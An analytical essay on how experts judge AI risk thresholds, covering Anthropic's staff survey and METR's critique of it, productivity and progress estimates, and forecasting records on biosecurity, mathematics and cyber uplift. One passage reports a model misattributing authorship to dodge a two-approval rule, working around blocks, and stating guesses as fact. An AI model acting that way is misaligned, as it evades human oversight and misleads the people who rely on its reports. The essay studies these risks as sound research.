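Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a wider assessment of the dangers from its models, used the Opus 4.6 survey as its main evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, which had access to the survey questions, examines that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

METR found a serious problem with the survey's answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand. The result would have been 0 of 16 even if every respondent had thought there was a 40% chance, so a survey with these options can't show that a risk is very low, however many people answer it. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

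It also doubted that staff could accurately estimate AI's effect on their work, based on its own experiments on software developers' productivity. It especially doubted predictions of what better scaffolding could achieve with a model that people had barely used.

METR considered the small sample, the wording and the follow-ups minor issues. The survey's title included the safety level it was meant to help rule in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Either could have encouraged staff to understate what the model could do. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five people it contacted, but METR saw only summaries of those conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".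 METR prefers to say that 15 people gave a chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI can greatly accelerate research without fully replacing a researcher. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the overall direction.

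METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed. A company can't have evidence from months of public use when it decides whether to release a model.

METR was not fully independent either, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not do so, and it removed nothing from the text. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the decision to release the model with its existing safeguards but thought Anthropic's system for making such decisions had broken down. He considered other companies' systems worse.

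### How much depended on the answers

The respondents work for the company whose model they are judging, which creates the same conflict of interest as when companies set their own thresholds. How much this matters depends partly on what the company would lose if respondents said the model had crossed the threshold.

A finding that Opus 4.5 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required Anthropic to write a full argument about misalignment. Anthropic had done only a preliminary check of the model's alignment, but was confident it could make the argument. It then promised to write such reports for all future frontier models that were clearly more capable, whether or not they crossed the threshold. A finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed it would therefore have added little to Anthropic's duties, since the company already met the security standard and was preparing the report.

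This was a sensible way to reduce staff's incentive to give a convenient answer. They might still worry about how outsiders would react to news that the company had automated junior researchers, or they might be proud of it, so their answers could still be biased in either direction.

Anthropic changed the thresholds themselves in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its policy. The new policy has a separate threshold for misalignment, which, as described earlier, depends on whether sabotage is plausible. Anthropic thinks several of its earlier models would have met this threshold. It therefore no longer waits for AI to replace a researcher before assessing misalignment risk, and it published a separate assessment of that risk for Mythos Preview.

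The threshold for automated research rose from replacing one entry-level researcher to either replacing the whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The Mythos Preview survey was still about replacing one entry-level employee. This question could have served as an early warning, since AI that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole staff, but it didn't cover acceleration.

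### From productivity to progress

Anthropic used staff estimates of productivity to help judge whether Mythos Preview could double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it is unclear what the estimated fourfold gain means or how far Anthropic endorses it, though it sounds more than large enough to meet that threshold. Taken straightforwardly, the figure would mean that AI helps as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now. If that were true, the author would expect powerful AI much sooner.

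Anthropic answers that productivity rises much faster than progress, because experiments also need computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one staff reported, or about fortyfold. A simple way to express this is

speed of progress = productivityᵏ

If a fortyfold gain only doubles the speed, k is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Cotra's later estimate that doubling takes a tenfold gain implies a k of about 0.3, so a fourfold gain makes progress 1.5 times as fast. In the square-root model described earlier, which covers only algorithmic progress, k is 0.5 and a fourfold gain exactly doubles the speed. The same staff estimate can therefore put a model well below the threshold or right at it, depending on k, which the staff weren't asked about.

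As a more direct measure, Anthropic also combined many benchmark results into one index and compared the index's recent rate of improvement with its earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as high, depending on where the comparison began. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused this increase, because the people behind the main advances confirmed in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. The company calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly.

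So the conclusion again depended on what employees said about their own work. Researchers could underrate AI's contribution because of faulty memory or pride, but people can also overrate it. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought.

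### Judging models by daily use

Anthropic based its verdict on Mythos Preview mainly on its extensive daily use of the model, rather than on the survey. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, judged this evidence, and Anthropic acknowledged that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for the judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has no separate section on a staff survey. It again relies mainly on daily use, and specifies that "competitive cost" means within a factor of five.

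Verdicts on the strongest models also determine the verdicts on weaker ones. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 to be below the research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. A mistake about Mythos 5 could therefore lead to mistakes about other models.

To support its judgement of Mythos 5, Anthropic used Claude to search 886 examples of everyday use for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, then chose some to publish. In 41 cases Mythos 5 had stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in nine it had worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of those nine, a code change needed two human approvals because an AI agent had written it. The model planned to list a person as the author so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it.

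Anthropic presents this as a way the model falls short of human researchers, and a company would not want an employee who evaded oversight. But evading oversight could also lead to a loss of control. In a test of whether AI can replace staff, such behaviour is a reason to place the model below the threshold, even though it makes the model more dangerous.

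## How these judgements have compared with later events

Researchers can score a forecast of when AI will reach a capability once AI has reached it or the forecast date has passed. They can rarely score a judgement about what harm the capability would make possible. A catastrophe would prove that the harm was feasible, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because people may not have attempted the harm or safeguards may have prevented it. Most comparisons with later events are therefore about timing, although a few studies test part of the path from capability to harm.

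### A threshold that AI had already passed

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) is about misuse rather than misalignment, but its conditions were specific enough for researchers to check whether AI had met them.

The panel consisted of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios about what language models could do, generally as measured in early 2026. They also considered safeguards. These are some of the median expert's answers:

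| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent jailbreaking and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Oddly, a test result raised the estimated risk slightly more than AI enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus did, though the latter sounds far more dangerous. Some experts may have thought that a model this good at troubleshooting would also help trained biologists with worse pathogens than influenza. But the difference is small and may only show that people can't estimate such risks to within a quarter of a percentage point.

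Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared AI with teams of virologists on the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team by April 2025. The study's paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, describes models as having "already crossed" the threshold. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological risk.

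The typical forecast was more than five years too late, and the condition was met before the forecasts were published. A regulator who tolerated a risk of 1% a year and trusted the panel's dates would have planned to have safeguards ready in the 2030s, although they were needed in 2025 according to the panel's own conditional estimates.

It is less clear whether the experts should now put the risk at 1.5%. Someone who gives a 0.3% risk overall, and 1.5% if AI passes the test by early 2026, can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing by then, by the same arithmetic that limited the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. So when these experts answered the conditional question, they were imagining that AI had progressed surprisingly fast. On learning that it has, they could raise their estimate to 1.5%, or they could decide that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought.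 The second response may be reasonable, but people who choose it every time AI passes a threshold will never act on any threshold.

Later events will give little help in choosing between the two figures. The probability of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

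### Other forecasts about AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity in 2022, gives a broader record on timing. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

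| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. But across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

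Part of the explanation may be that the superforecasters tended to expect less change, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on other topics. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. So the two groups' equal accuracy overall doesn't mean they are equally good at forecasting AI.

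Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Neither rule helps estimate a capability threshold for catastrophe, because there is no trend in past AI catastrophes to extend and a prediction of no change would be right every year until the first one happens.

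Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 review of forecasts about MATH and other benchmarks, reports that the first results were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Its author had underestimated progress too. But forecasters have also overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were close to 90%, partly because scores had often climbed quickly on other benchmarks. The best score was only about 80%, so assuming that AI always arrives earlier than experts say would have been wrong in this case.

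### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous mathematical problems. Only one had been solved by August 2025, when the monthly expert panel LEAP began its second survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the other six. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave less than 30%.

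AI solved one of the problems within a year of the survey. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented a proof by an internal system that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

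Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise doesn't show that 10% was a bad forecast. Two such proofs within eleven weeks, with systems from different companies, are harder to attribute to luck. The written reasons are easier to judge than the number. Many people who gave low forecasts argued that current kinds of AI could not make the conceptual breakthroughs these problems require, and that argument has failed. People who gave high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. They were right that a solution was near, although OpenAI published it rather than Google DeepMind.

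Other low forecasts were based on the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so several respondents thought 2027 was almost impossible however good AI became. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the money. If the question were about awarding a prize, a forecast of 1% for 2027 could still be excellent. Respondents also disagreed about how much help counts as substantial. Forecasts about timing can therefore depend on how respondents interpret the rules as well as what they believe about AI.

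In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster said that this question had not felt harder than others, but that a question's difficulty depends on how accurate people turn out to be. People's sense of how well they understand a question may be just as poor a guide to their accuracy when they judge thresholds, where they will have no result to check their answers against.

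### Turning test scores into risk

The biosecurity panel had to judge what a test score meant for the real world. A small pilot on cyberattacks shows how much experts can disagree about that step, even when they agree about the score. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of the method described above for expressing risk as a function of benchmark results in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They divided an attack on a large company into six stages and, for one stage, asked experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in developing and deploying malware. The experts assumed that the group had full access to the model and had completed the previous stages.

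Murray and colleagues measured ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises whose difficulty is indicated by the fastest human team's time. They chose five of these exercises as capability levels. Experts had only 15 minutes for each level, including discussion. The experts also received a starting figure of 25% for a group without AI, taken from professional forecasters in another study.

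The experts worked in two groups, with people from the same organisation in different groups. The table shows the range of final estimates in each group.

| Fastest human time on the hardest exercise solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

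The groups nearly agreed about weak models but disagreed widely about strong ones. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them greatly. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than isolated exercises and that few criminals know how to use a model well. If a regulator wanted to act once the chance of success reached 50%, Group A's estimates would put the threshold at the four-hour exercise, while Group B's estimates stayed below 50% across the whole scale.

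Only five experts' answers remain for the last three exercises, three from Group A and two from Group B. Murray and colleagues excluded two other experts who had misunderstood the question. On the hardest exercise, the five answers average 58%, but none of them is close to that average.

The discussions probably contributed to the gap. On the four-hour exercise, one member of Group A first said 40%, then moved to 55% after talking to colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether an exercise resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. If these two people had swapped groups, their final answers might have been quite different. A panel that meets as one group could agree closely without learning that another panel would have agreed on something else.

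Participants also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate for each new exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues' later method spreads the two rounds of estimates over a longer period. This gives people more time to think but doesn't show whether hacking exercises predict successful crime. The pilot recommends investigating that with uplift studies, which are experiments that measure how much AI helps people do something close to the real task.

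### What novices could do with AI's help

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, has since run a study of this kind. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from mid-2025. It had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models. The main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks related to reconstructing a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes what 77 forecasters expected before they saw the results.

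| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters had expected too much of AI. The two percentages correspond to five people in one group and four in the other, so this small trial can't rule out that AI helped a little. If the true success rate with AI were 10%, a group that size would produce four or fewer successes about one time in ten, but at 27% it would almost never do so.

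Forecasts in the two biology studies were wrong in opposite directions. AI matched top virologists on a test years before most participants expected, but models from about the same time helped novices in the laboratory much less than forecasters had predicted. A threshold defined by the test would have taken effect earlier than expected, when the danger, at least from novices, was smaller than people assumed. The trial doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist, who may be more likely to cause an epidemic.

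Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Before people saw the trial's results, their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the earlier study. But o3 had already met the condition that the first panel expected to raise the risk to 1.5%, and the new definition was broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Many of the respondents were probably different, so the results don't show that anyone was inconsistent. The new respondents may also have trusted existing safeguards, not known about o3's result, or thought the test mattered less than the first panel had. Still, anyone who had used the first study to predict expert opinion after AI passed the test would have expected a median of 1.5%, five times the actual figure.

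Answers about practical abilities were more stable. Forecasters in the second survey put the outbreak risk at 1.3% if half of novices with AI completed the core tasks, close to the 1.25% that experts had given if half of non-experts could synthesise influenza. The comparison is rough because the conditions differ, and agreement between surveys doesn't make either figure accurate. Still, it suggests that experts' views are steadier about what laboratory success would mean than about what a test score means.

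The results changed opinions only modestly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The respondents now expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial would test these forecasts, which imply much slower improvement than AI has shown on most benchmarks.

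### Whether accuracy on timing should earn trust on thresholds

Threshold estimates are conditional on AI reaching a given capability, so an expert can be wrong by ten years about when that happens and still be right about what follows. A forecaster who predicted every benchmark score correctly could still be wrong about the consequences, because someone who knows a great deal about training models might know very little about how institutions would respond to a dangerous one.

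The evidence so far suggests that the two skills are largely separate. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This is a fairly weak test, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI and results on different benchmarks tend to rise together. There is another hint in the laboratory trial. Superforecasters had predicted AI's benchmark scores less accurately than experts, but they were the most accurate group on how much AI would help novices. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate. This reversal may be partly chance, because the samples were different and the gaps between groups in the trial survey were not statistically significant.

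A poor record on timing should still count against some judgements about thresholds. If someone thought AI could not solve a Millennium Prize problem because it only recombines known ideas, and thinks AI could never devise a way around human oversight for the same reason, the proofs weaken both conclusions. But if their forecast was low because of the two-year rule for prizes, the proofs are no reason to trust them less about loss of control. To use a forecasting record this way, researchers need the forecasters' written reasons as well as their scores.

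Errors in forecasting when AI will reach a threshold also affect how people use it, even if the threshold itself is right. If forecast dates tend to be too late, as most of those above were, the case for preparing before the 50% date is stronger. It is also sensible to test current models against every condition in a survey before publishing the results, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the virology test.

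Accurately predicting the results of trials like Active Site's would be a better reason to trust an expert's judgement about thresholds, because such trials measure some of what must happen for a capability to lead to harm. Researchers could do something similar for misalignment. A company could instruct models of different abilities to sabotage a realistic project, then test whether its monitoring catches them. Before the test, experts would predict how often each model's sabotage would succeed. Their errors would show whether they tend to overrate AI or the safeguards.

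Even this would leave much of the disagreement unresolved. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial initially gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far below the 0.3% for everyone, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. The number of novices who can complete a task is weak evidence of how many people would try to cause an epidemic. Similarly, a sabotage test in which the model follows instructions would not show how often a model would attempt sabotage without them.
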